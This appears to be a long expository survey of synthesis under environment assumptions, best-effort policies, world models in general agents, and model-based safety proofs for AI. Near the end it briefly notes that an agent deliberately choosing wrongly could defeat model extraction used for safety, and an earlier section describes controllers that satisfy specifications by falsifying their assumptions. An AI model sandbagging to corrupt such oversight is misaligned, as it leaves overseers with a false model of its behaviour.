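Designers usually write a formula instead of listing environment strategies. A formula such as GF open describes runs, which depend on both the agent and the environment. Aminof and colleagues therefore let a formula ω stand for all the environment strategies that enforce it, that is, those that make ω true whatever the agent does. The formula counts as an environment assumption only if at least one strategy enforces it.

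GF open passes this test, because the environment controls the door and could leave it open. F move, "the robot eventually moves", fails because it is a prediction about the robot. If the robot stands still forever, the formula is false no matter what the environment does, so no environment strategy enforces it.

The environment may also be able to enforce two statements separately but not together. Suppose that pressing a green button opens the door at the next step, and pressing a red button shuts it. The environment can enforce either rule alone, but not both if the robot can press the two buttons at once.

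Checking whether an LTL formula qualifies as an assumption about the environment is 2-EXP-complete, as hard as synthesis. The check is synthesis with the roles reversed, since it determines whether the environment can guarantee the formula against every agent policy.

### "Assumption implies goal"

An obvious way to use an assumption ω is to look for a policy that guarantees ω → γ, meaning that the assumption implies the goal γ. This formula is true on every run where ω is false or γ is true, and ordinary synthesis programs can handle it. Aminof and colleagues show that guaranteeing this formula is not the same as achieving γ assuming ω, although a policy that does one exists exactly when a policy that does the other exists.

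One direction has a short proof. Suppose a policy guarantees ω → γ. Any environment strategy that enforces ω makes ω true on its run with this policy, so γ is also true on that run. The policy therefore achieves γ assuming ω.

The reverse fails, and the counterexample needs only one fact for each player and one step. Let the environment's fact be "the bell rings" and the robot's fact "the robot stops". The formulas are

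- ω: if the bell rings, the robot stops
- γ: if the bell rings, the robot doesn't stop.

The environment can't make the robot stop, so it can enforce ω only by not ringing the bell. If the bell doesn't ring, γ is true whatever the robot does. Every policy, including "always stop", therefore achieves γ assuming ω. But "always stop" doesn't guarantee ω → γ, because if the bell rings, the robot stops, so ω is true and γ is false.

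To achieve γ assuming ω, a policy need only achieve γ in environments that would keep ω true against any policy. To achieve the implication, it must also achieve γ in environments that keep ω true against this particular policy but might violate it against another. Aminof and colleagues consider the second requirement too pessimistic, because the environment has no access to the agent's choice of policy.

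A robot that never stops satisfies both requirements in the bell example. The general theorem says that if some policy achieves γ assuming ω, then some policy, perhaps a different one, guarantees ω → γ. The proof starts from the opposite case:

1. Suppose no policy guarantees ω → γ.
2. By a theorem that Donald Martin proved in 1975, games of this kind are determined. If the agent can't guarantee a formula, the environment has a single strategy that makes the formula false against every policy.
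3. An implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part false. So this strategy makes ω true and γ false against every policy.
4. Because it always makes ω true, it is one of the strategies that the assumption allows.
5. Every policy fails to achieve γ against it, so no policy achieves γ assuming ω.

Step 2 relies on determinacy because, without it, each policy might fail against a different environment, and none of these environments would have to enforce ω. This happens when the robot and the guard choose doors at the same moment, because no single choice by the guard stops the robot at both doors. In reactive synthesis the players take turns and see each other's moves, which rules this out. The proof doesn't carry over directly to an agent that sees only part of the state.

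The theorem means that a designer can give ω → γ to an existing synthesis program, and any policy it returns will achieve the goal γ under the assumption ω.

### A planning domain as an assumption

The action descriptions that a planner uses are also an environment assumption. A planning domain specifies the possible initial states, which actions are available in each state, and which states may follow. Aminof and colleagues turn this into the formula

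init ∧ (G δ ∨ (δ U ¬pre)),

where init means that the first state is a permitted one, δ that the next state is one the domain allows, and pre that the agent's current action is available. The formula requires the environment to follow the domain for as long as the agent chooses available actions. After an unavailable action, the environment may do anything.

The environment can't force the agent to choose only available actions, so respecting the preconditions becomes part of the agent's goal. A simpler formula, requiring every step to follow the domain, fails the test because it implies that the agent always chooses available actions.

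Such a domain makes the single-actor assumption if δ lets the door change only when the robot opens or shuts it. If δ lets the door change at any step, the designer has dropped the assumption, and the robot may no longer be able to guarantee anything that depends on the door. Adding GF open restores some of these guarantees without requiring the designer to model whoever operates the door.

Planners often also assume fairness, meaning that if the agent performs the same action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome follows infinitely often. Under this assumption, if a push either opens a stuck door or leaves it shut, a robot that keeps pushing will eventually get through. Fairness involves no probabilities, and an environment can satisfy it by cycling through the outcomes. When the goal is to reach some state, assuming fairness gives the same answers as assuming random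 outcomes, but the answers can differ for more complicated temporal goals.

Aminof and colleagues show that planning with nondeterministic actions, with fairness, and with extra restrictions on the environment are all special cases of their definition.

### What the computation costs

A synthesis program first translates its formulas into an automaton, which reads the run step by step and tracks what still has to happen. If the agent must reach its goal in finitely many steps, the program can then work backwards from the set of states where the agent has achieved it. The program repeatedly adds the states from which the agent has a move that leads into the set however the environment responds, an operation described in *Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026). It stops when there are no more states to add. The agent can guarantee success if the set then contains the initial state.

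Suppose the robot is waiting in front of a door that never stays shut for more than three steps in a row. The program starts with the state "through" and adds "open", because the robot can walk through. It then adds "shut for three steps", because the door must open next, followed by "shut for two steps" and "shut for one step". Without the limit, there is only one state called "shut", and the program never adds it because waiting there may lead straight back to it. This calculation can't handle GF open (the door is open infinitely often) either, because the wait still has no limit. GF open requires parity automata, which read endless runs. They give each state a number, called a colour, and accept a run if the largest colour that keeps coming back is even.

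Aminof and colleagues found the following complexity for synthesis under assumptions:

| Assumption and goal written as | Complexity |
|---|---|
| LTL formulas about endless runs | 2-EXP-complete |
| LTL formulas about finite runs | 2-EXP-complete |
| Parity automata | polynomial in the number of states, exponential in the number of colours |
| Automata that read finite runs | P-complete |

Synthesis from LTL formulas is already 2-EXP-complete without any assumption about the environment, so adding domain knowledge doesn't raise the complexity class. Most of the computation goes into translating the formula into an automaton, because the number of states can be doubly exponential in the formula's length.

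The complexity also depends on which part of the problem grows. With the formulas fixed, the problem is EXP-complete in the size of the planning domain, as is ordinary planning with nondeterministic actions and full observability, but with the domain fixed, it is 2-EXP-complete in the length of the formulas. Planning for a large building with two short rules about its doors is therefore more likely to be feasible than planning for a small building with a long list of rules.

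Restricting the form of the assumption can make synthesis easier. A safety property must hold for every finite beginning of the run, as in "the door never stays shut for more than three steps". A reachability property must hold for at least one finite beginning, as in "somebody opens the door at least once". *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) gives algorithms for all twelve combinations of such goals and assumptions. The worst case is still 2-EXP-complete, but the algorithms need only automata for finite runs, which are much easier to handle in practice. If the formulas refer only to the past, as in "the door has been open at least once", the complexity falls to EXP-complete. The automata are also often far smaller than the worst case allows.

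Safety assumptions also have the advantage that a program can apply them before it looks for a policy. Zhu and De Giacomo (2022) explain in *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* that an environment strategy enforces a safety assumption exactly when it stays within the states from which the environment can still satisfy the assumption. A program can therefore find these states first and delete every environment move that leaves them.

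Extra expressive power can make the problem unsolvable in general. *First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended Version)* (2025) lets a designer assume facts about numbers, such as that a reading is never negative and rises by at most 2 per step. Synthesis is then undecidable, even if the formulas only compare whole-number variables with each other or with constants.

### When the assumption is false

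A guarantee made under an assumption holds only as long as the assumption is true. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes a flight control system that has to work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When too many arrive, the implication "assumption implies goal" is true whatever the system does next. A synthesis program might therefore produce a system that stops serving planes altogether, although it could have handled most of them. One possible reason is that a system that does nothing after a violation can be smaller.

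The parcel robot can detect that some kinds of assumption are false, but not others. If the door has been shut for 6 minutes, the robot can tell that "the door never stays shut for more than 5 minutes" is false. No amount of waiting can disprove GF open, because the door might always open later. If somebody has bricked up the doorway, a robot that relies on GF open will wait for ever, even after the way round has reopened.

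Bloem and colleagues review several ways to make a system less fragile. One is to rank the outcomes so that achieving the goal always counts for more than a broken assumption. Another, called k-resilience, requires the system to keep its guarantees through up to k violations, as long as it has enough time to recover before any more occur. For the door, a policy could tolerate one closure of more than 5 minutes per trip but not two. These methods make the guarantee hold in more environments, but never in all of them.

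A program can also propose the assumption. Bloem and colleagues describe work by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann that starts with an impossible goal and computes a restriction on the environment that makes it achievable. A smallest set of forbidden environment moves can be found efficiently, but finding a smallest set of "again and again" conditions is NP-hard. The computed assumption would be sufficient for the goal, but somebody still has to check whether it is true of the building.

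### Succeeding by breaking the assumption

An agent can also make the implication true by making the assumption false. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, a football coach promises to win a match provided no player gets injured. He can keep this promise by injuring a player himself in the last few minutes.

Their technical example is a system that has to grant every request one step later. The assumption is that the environment keeps sending requests but waits for each one to be granted before sending the next. If the system never grants anything, the environment must either stop sending requests or send a second one too early. Both make the assumption false, so the system satisfies the implication from the assumption to the requirement.

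Aminof and colleagues' definition excludes this assumption, because the environment can't enforce it against a system that never grants. If the environment can enforce an assumption, the agent can never force it to become false. Bloem and colleagues regard this requirement as rather strong, and it does exclude some sensible knowledge about cooperative partners. For example, a porter may hand out parcels all day but always wait for the robot to report one delivery before he hands out the next. He can't keep handing out parcels if the robot never reports. The designer can usually add the missing condition, so that the assumption becomes "*if* the robot reports every delivery, the porter keeps handing out parcels". The porter can enforce that, and the robot gains nothing by not reporting.

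Another remedy is to require the system to respect its safety goals for at least as long as the environment respects its safety assumptions, as in GR(1), a restricted form of LTL that also allows efficient synthesis. If the goal is to grant each request one step later, a system that refuses every grant then loses, because it breaks the goal before the environment breaks its assumptions. But the system can still win by refusing if the goal is only to grant each request eventually, because it doesn't break that goal at any particular step.

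When runs are finite, the agent decides when they end, so it can also make the assumption false by stopping early. Camacho and colleagues' vacuum cleaner can stop after the first step, when the cat has been in only one room. "The cat eventually leaves each room" is then false, and the robot has satisfied the implication without cleaning anything. The enforceability test detects this problem too, because the cat cannot visit both rooms before the robot stops if the robot stops at once. Camacho and colleagues solve the problem by evaluating only the goal over the finite part of the run, and the assumption over the endless run, including what would happen after the robot stops. They also show that the implication does work for safety assumptions, with a small change to how the formula treats the last step.

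### Best-effort policies

If no policy guarantees the goal, an ordinary synthesis program reports that there is no solution. So a robot that can assume nothing about a door gets no instructions, even though the door may well open. *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States* (2008) points out that a policy that keeps trying may win even from a position where it can't force a win.

Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, in *Best-Effort Synthesis* (2021), apply this idea to environment assumptions. One policy strictly dominates another if it achieves the goal against every permitted environment strategy that the other succeeds against, and against at least one more. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it.

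For the parcel robot, "wait until the door opens" dominates "wait ten minutes, then leave for good" because it succeeds in all the same cases and also when the door first opens after eleven minutes. The ten-minute policy is therefore not best-effort. Repeatedly walking away and coming back to look is also best-effort. One environment might open the door for good only if the robot stays at the first step, and another only if it walks away at that step. No policy succeeds in both, so neither waiting until the door opens nor repeatedly leaving and returning dominates the other.

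The definition also has an equivalent in terms of positions. After any history, the agent is in one of three situations:

- winning: it can guarantee the goal under the assumption
- pending: it can't guarantee the goal, but it can still succeed against some permitted environment
- losing: it can no longer succeed against any permitted environment.

A best-effort policy guarantees the goal from every winning position it reaches and keeps some chance of success from every pending position.

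Best-effort policies always exist, and if a guarantee is possible, every best-effort policy provides it. Finding one is 2-EXP-complete, the same as ordinary synthesis, whereas the best earlier method gave only a quadruply exponential bound. The algorithm combines two policies. It first finds the winning positions and a policy that guarantees success from them. For the other positions, it removes the environment moves that would break the assumption and looks for a run that succeeds if the environment cooperates. The agent follows that run as long as the environment does, and switches to the guaranteed policy if it reaches a winning position. *ltlf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic* (2023) reports only a small overhead in planning domains compared with looking for a guarantee alone.

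Replacing the goal with the implication "assumption implies goal" doesn't work for best-effort policies. Aminof and colleagues give the example of the Star Wars droid C-3PO loading boxes onto a ship. He assumes that his captors will dismantle him if he stops while boxes remain or if the ship has to leave before he has finished, and that rescue comes two steps after he sees Luke Skywalker. His goal is to stay intact until he is safe. Under this assumption, a best-effort policy keeps loading. But in an environment that breaks these rules, he might be spared if he loads nothing at first, and otherwise the ship might leave early and he might be dismantled. Loading nothing then makes the implication true because the assumption is false, while loading makes the implication false because the assumption holds and he is dismantled. So no policy that starts by loading can dominate one that doesn't,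 and a policy that is certain to get him dismantled under the real rules can count as best-effort for the implication.

*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) also considers dominant policies, which do at least as well as every other policy against every permitted environment. Every policy that guarantees the goal is dominant, and every dominant policy is best-effort. A dominant policy doesn't always exist. For example, the robot that has to stay or walk away has none. Finding a policy is equally hard in the worst case for all three kinds. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) extends the approach to several agents that work under a common process, each with assumptions about the others' policies. Finding one agent's policy is again 2-EXP-complete, whether the policy has to guarantee the goal or only be best-effort.

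When no policy can guarantee success, a best-effort policy may succeed only rarely. Suppose two doors lead to the recipient, and the north door opens on most days while the south door hardly ever does. Waiting forever at the south door is still best-effort, because in some permitted environment only that door opens. A robot that knew the probabilities would go north. The designer can rule out waiting at the south door by assuming that the north door opens again and again, but only if the designer is prepared to rely on that assumption.

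The best-effort criterion also places no constraint on a policy once the goal is out of reach. If the goal is to deliver the parcel within 5 minutes and the door is still shut after 4, every policy fails from then on, so going home with the parcel is as good as taking the way round. Designers can avoid this by stating more than one goal. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) studies goals arranged in tiers, which for the robot could be "deliver the parcel" and, above that, "deliver it within 5 minutes".

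*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) gives each goal a weight instead. Suppose delivery is worth 10 points, arriving within 5 minutes is worth another 3, and the way round is open again. The robot can guarantee 10 points by going round. Trying the door first also guarantees 10, since the robot can still turn back, and earns 13 if the door is open. The paper calls a policy "max-guarantee" if it secures the highest total the agent can be sure of. A "max-observation" policy also takes advantage of what the environment turns out to do, so it always does at least as well.

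## What an explicit model gains and costs

In the last few examples, the robot had one or two statements about the door. A designer can also give an agent a model that predicts the result of every action in every state, or let the agent learn one. Many researchers now call this a "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term for other kinds of model, such as video generators and learned simulators. Here the term means an estimate of the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a). An agent with such a model may need far less experience, but it may also act on false predictions.

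### Fewer numbers to learn

Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts describe a building, such as which doors are open and which lights are on. The building then has 2²⁰ possible states, or about a million. A full table for one action lists the probability of each next state from each current state, so it has 2⁴⁰ entries, or about 10¹².

Now suppose the designer knows that the next value of each fact depends on the current values of at most three others. Three facts have eight combinations of values, and the model needs one probability for each, so 20 × 8 = 160 numbers describe the action. The probability of a whole next state is the product of the probabilities for its facts:

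p(s′ | s, a) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ′ | the three facts that affect xᵢ, a).

The product is correct only if the facts change independently, given the current state. Two doors that slam in the same draught violate this condition, unless the designer adds the draught as another fact.

The robot also needs fewer observations. It takes up to about 400 observations to estimate a probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Each time the robot performs the action, it gets one observation for each of the 20 facts. If the eight combinations for each fact come up equally often, about 3,200 tries are enough for all 160 estimates. With the full table, the robot would need a million tries just to perform the action once in every state.

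Kearns and Koller proved a guarantee based on this saving in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (1999). Their learner knows which facts affect which, but not the probabilities. It counts how often it has seen each small combination of facts and treats a state as known once it has enough data on every combination in that state. In an unknown state, it can gather data on a combination it has rarely seen. There are only 160 counts for each action, so the learner soon runs out of unknown combinations, even if it has never entered most of the million states. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of probabilities in the model instead of the number of states.

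This guarantee assumes that the learner has a good planning algorithm, and planning remains hard. After one step, a fact depends on three earlier facts. After two steps it can depend on nine, and after three steps on all 20. The best action may therefore depend on the whole state, even though each rule is short. Planning with full observability is EXP-complete when the description lists facts instead of states, as the results on concise descriptions showed. The short description reduces the experience the robot needs, but not the worst-case computation.

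A model is also useful for more than one goal. A robot that learned how the doors behave while it was delivering parcels can use the same model to plan a round for collecting rubbish. If it has learned only the best route for parcels, it has to learn the rubbish round from scratch.

If the designer leaves out a fact that matters, such as the day of the week, no amount of data will correct the mistake.

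### A rule that may be wrong

Suppose somebody tells the parcel robot that the door is shut exactly when a cleaning cart is in view from the starting point. The cart is in view half the time. If the rule is right, the robot goes round in 10 minutes when it sees the cart and goes through the door in 4 when it doesn't, so its trips average 7 minutes.

If the cart's presence is unrelated to whether the door is open, the robot still takes 10 minutes when it sees the cart. Otherwise it tries the door, which is open half the time, and takes 9 minutes on average, so its overall average is 9.5 minutes. A robot that ignores the cart and always tries the door averages 9 minutes in both cases.

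Let c be the robot's confidence that the rule is right. Following the rule then takes

7c + 9.5(1 − c) = 9.5 − 2.5c

minutes on average. This is less than 9 if c is above 0.2, so the robot should follow a rule that it thinks is probably false. It saves 2 minutes if the rule is right and loses only half a minute if the rule is wrong. In general, a rule that saves G when right and loses L when wrong is worth following if

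c > L / (L + G).

The threshold rises if mistakes waste more time. Suppose a robot that follows the rule drives at the door without checking it when no cart is in view, and hits the door if it is shut. If the cart is unrelated to the door, the robot hits the door on a quarter of trips, because half the trips have no cart in view and the door is shut on half of those. The table shows how the threshold depends on the time lost in a collision.

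| Minutes lost in a collision | Average loss if the rule is wrong | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 190 | 48 | 0.96 |

A robot that looks at the door before driving through avoids the collision, and the confidence it needs falls back to 0.2. Checking a model during use can therefore matter more than being sure of it beforehand.

The robot can also test the rule. If it starts with a confidence of 0.1 in the rule, it ignores the cart and goes to the door every day, where it sees whether the rule was right. One day of disagreement disproves the rule. Each day of agreement doubles the odds in its favour, because an unrelated cart would agree with it half the time. After two days of agreement, the robot's confidence is 4/13, or about 0.31, and it starts to follow the rule.

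Once the robot follows the rule, it no longer sees the door on days with a cart. If somebody removes the door, the robot still goes round on those days and averages 7 minutes instead of 4. Everything it observes on the other days agrees with the rule, so, like the pessimistic robot, it never finds out.

### The case for acting without one

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that robots could do without internal models. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises his position as the view that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from repeated perception and action. The robot that walks to the door, looks, and turns back if it is shut works this way. It doesn't predict whether the door will be open, so a false prediction can't mislead it. It averages 9 minutes, the best any robot can do without advance information.

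Looking on arrival is too late if the mistake is permanent, as it is for the robot in the lobby with two one-way doors.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, compared the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He found that programs with built-in human knowledge did well at first but eventually lost to general methods that used more computation for search and learning. Unlike Brooks, Sutton objects to building in human knowledge, not to models as such. His own Dyna architecture plans with a model that the agent learns. His argument counts against giving the robot the cart rule, but not against letting it discover the rule.

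The evidence in *The Bitter Lesson* comes from problems where data is plentiful or failed trials do little harm. A chess program can lose a million games without damage, but a single fall down the stairs may destroy a robot. Kearns and Koller's learner is a compromise between the two approaches, since people specify which facts affect which and the learner estimates the probabilities.

### What an agent's choices reveal

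An agent can learn without a model by recording how well each action has worked. The parcel robot could record that the door route takes 9 minutes on average and the way round takes 10. But anyone who knows the walking times can solve 14 − 10p = 9 and conclude that the door is open half the time. The robot's records therefore contain part of a model, even though the robot never built one.

Richens and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They assume an environment with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the state and chooses its actions deterministically. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, each of which it must reach now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

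Suppose that for every goal of depth at most n, where n is above 1, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then an observer can estimate every transition probability p from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. Even an agent that often fails reveals an accurate model if it maintains its relative success rate on long enough goals.

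The proof uses bets. Suppose a push opens a stuck door with unknown probability p, and the observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press the left button and then have the door open on at most r of 20 pushes, or press the right button and then have it open on more than r. The robot has to choose a button before it starts pushing. If p is 0.3, the median number of successes is 6, so a perfect robot presses the right button for every r up to 5 and the left button from 6 onwards. The observer finds the r at which the robot switches, divides by 20 and gets 0.3. An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, because the two bets are almost equally good near the median. The observer needs to know only which button the robot would press for each r, and doesn't have to watch it push the door.

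The bound is much less useful for rare events. With p = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error can be almost 0.005, nearly five times p, so the agent might not know whether a one-in-a-thousand accident can happen.

The result also does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals. To have the best chance of opening the door with its next action, a robot has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing useful about the transition probabilities from such an agent.

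The method was tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on records of random behaviour. Agents with longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the recovered models. But the average error was low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the bound suggests. The method therefore seems to work even when agents fail at some goals, at least in an environment this small.

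### Whether the theorem answers Brooks

The theorem shows that a general agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the agent uses this information to plan.

The agent's generality is essential. A fixed policy for one goal in the test environment picks one of 5 actions in each of 20 states, so it contains at most about 46 bits of information. A full model of such an environment has up to 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent that only delivers parcels could therefore perform perfectly without anything like a full model.

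Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, which removes a key reason for trying to avoid models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as showing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents, and trains language models to predict how an agent's environment will respond. But the theorem does not require designers to build a model separately. If training an agent on many different goals produces the same information anyway, a designer could follow Brooks's method and still end up with an agent that contains a model.

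The theorem relies on both complete knowledge and a single actor. The agent sees the whole state, and the transition probabilities are fixed. Other people can therefore be present only if they follow a fixed rule, which the guard who reads the robot's route plan does not.

### Agents that see only part of the state

Cifuentes (2026) drops two of the theorem's conditions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The agent may choose at random, as long as δ is below 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin to choose its button has at least half the best possible chance of success, but nothing can be learned from its choices. The same proof therefore can't work when δ is 1/2 or more.

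Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for deterministic agents. Suppose the robot chooses perfectly. If it would rather bet on one push opening the door than on three pushes in a row failing, then p is at least (1 − p)³, so p is at least about 0.32. If it would rather bet on two failures in a row than on one success, then p is at most (1 − p)², so p is at most about 0.38. Longer runs of successes and failures narrow this range further, and the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the bound of Richens and colleagues.

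The extension to partial observability is more surprising, because it applies even to an agent that can't see anything. The goals still concern the real state and there is no time limit, so a blind robot that moves at random will eventually push the door 20 times. The only decision that matters is which button to press first. The robot may succeed without knowing that it has. Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd. If the goals concerned observations instead, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking longer might also invalidate the result.

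*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead uses bets about future observations, such as "if you go down the corridor, you will see an open door". An agent that does well on average must bet on the right side in most cases that aren't close to even. But a robot that bets on "open" might consider this 60% or 99% likely, so the observer can't recover the probability from one bet.

The observer can recover the robot's probability by offering it a choice between the bet and a lottery. If the robot prefers the bet to a lottery that wins 65% of the time, but prefers a lottery that wins 75% of the time to the bet, its probability is between 65% and 75%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 5 percentage points. Nayebi also proves that an agent with low average regret has to remember the difference between histories that end in the same observation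 but call for opposite, confident bets. The theorems don't require the agent to know anything that the bets never test.

An agent may also have to remember which environment it is in. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study this in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* Suppose two buildings have identical corners, but a robot has to turn left in one and right in the other, and a wrong turn adds 4 minutes. If the robot always reaches the corner and its average time in each building is within 0.4 minutes of the best possible, it can turn the wrong way at most 10% of the time in either. Ignoring discounting, the distributions of its memory in the two buildings can then overlap by at most 20%. An agent doesn't have to remember differences between environments that never affect which action is best.

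This theorem describes agents that succeed, but it doesn't show that success is possible. For example, no memory could help the robot in the lobby with one-way doors.

### Modelling only part of the world

A partial model predicts only the actions or facts that matter for a decision. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) study such models in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. An affordance pairs a state with an action that is likely, in that state, to do what the agent intends. Picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room. The researchers report a proof that an agent capable of a range of basic tasks like this one must contain a partial model, which is weaker than proving that it must contain a full one.

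Partial models save computation because the planner doesn't have to consider every action. With 30 actions per step there are 810,000 sequences of four actions, but with 5 there are 625. In tests with a tabletop robot arm, Khetarpal and colleagues used language models both to select actions and to predict their results, and obtained higher rewards than with full models. The selection has to be accurate, though. When the planner had a perfect simulator but the wrong list of actions for stacking three blocks, it failed badly, especially with little time to search.

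In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) propose another kind of model, a counterfactual one, for environments where a lot changes whatever the agent does. Suppose the robot's trip takes 14 minutes on a day when the corridors are crowded. An ordinary model would have to predict the crowd. A counterfactual model starts from the trip that actually happened and predicts how it would have gone if the robot had taken another route through the same crowd. Comparing the two trips shows how much of the delay came from the robot's choice of route and how much from bad luck.

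Kim and colleagues found that such models are easier to learn than ordinary ones, and lead to better policies, when the environment's own changes are harder to predict than the effects of the agent's actions. This makes it easier to drop the single-actor assumption, because the robot can learn from what people did without having to predict it. But such a model needs a completed trip to start from, so the robot can't use it alone to predict how crowded the corridors will be tomorrow.

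A counterfactual model also needs information that the transition probabilities don't contain, as Nayebi proves. Suppose a red and a green button each open the door half the time. A hidden switch might make either both buttons work or neither, or it might always make exactly one of them work. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases. But if the robot presses red and nothing happens, green would also have failed in the first case but would have opened the door in the second.

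### Proofs of safety relative to a model

A designer can also use an explicit model to prove that an AI system is safe, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The paper argues that advanced AI may need safety standards at least as strict as the high standards critical infrastructure already has to meet. It also proposes that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should be responsible for showing that their systems are safe.

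Errors in the model weaken what the proof guarantees. If the model's probability for any event at the next step may be wrong by up to ε, its probability of an accident within T steps may be wrong by up to Tε. If a robot takes 1,000 steps a day and ε is 0.0001, a proof that the daily risk of an accident is at most 0.1% in the model guarantees only that the real risk is at most 10.1%.

The main objection is that nobody can write an accurate enough model of people and the physical world. *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence* (Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a robot that recharges itself at home. If charging drains the house's solar batteries, the owner may be unable to cook dinner, and a model that covers only the robot and its charger would miss this. The paper also notes that researchers can't yet express some requirements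 in a formal language, so even with a perfect model, the verifier might lack a complete specification.

A safety proof can cover a range of human behaviour without predicting exactly what people will do. Like an environment assumption, the model can specify that range and require the robot to be safe throughout it. Suppose people walk at up to 2 metres per second, and the robot drives at up to 1 metre per second and stops within half a second. In that time, a person can move 1 metre and the robot half a metre. If the robot brakes whenever somebody is within 1.5 metres, it will stop before they touch. The proof holds whichever way people walk, but fails if somebody runs or the robot's sensors miss them. The braking rule also makes the robot less useful, since a robot in a crowded corridor might never move.

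Richens and colleagues agree that AI systems may become capable faster than people can model the environments those systems act in, but they suggest extracting the missing model from the system itself. By their theorem, the extracted model becomes more accurate as the system gets better at long tasks, which is also when many safety problems become more serious.

This would be less helpful for preventing accidents than it sounds. Under the bound, estimating a one-in-a-thousand risk to within 0.0001, with δ = 0.1, requires an agent that can handle goals with more than 200,000 subgoals. The method also depends on the agent trying to achieve the goals the observer gives it. If the agent deliberately makes the wrong choices, the theorem doesn't apply and the extracted model can be wrong.

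A designer can limit the damage from a false model by having the system check the model as it runs. If the robot detects somebody moving faster than 2 metres per second, the model is wrong, and the robot can switch to a simpler controller that keeps it still. This reduces the risk from later mistakes, but the switch may come too late to prevent the first one.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded research on these questions, including Cifuentes's extension of the theorem, through its Safeguarded AI programme. By 2026, researchers had made more progress on what an agent's choices reveal than on proving that an agent is safe around people. Yamin and colleagues tested their predictions in a grid world, and Khetarpal and colleagues worked with a robot arm on a table. One open problem Cifuentes lists is which parts of the environment an observer can recover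 when the agent's goals concern only what it can observe.

Nayebi gives conditions under which an observer could recover a compact model even with partial observability. Nayebi suggests these conditions may hold for restricted tasks with a limited number of steps, in settings people can reset. A robot that follows fixed routes on a closed warehouse floor might meet them. They are much less likely to hold in a public building, where people can change their habits in response to the robot.
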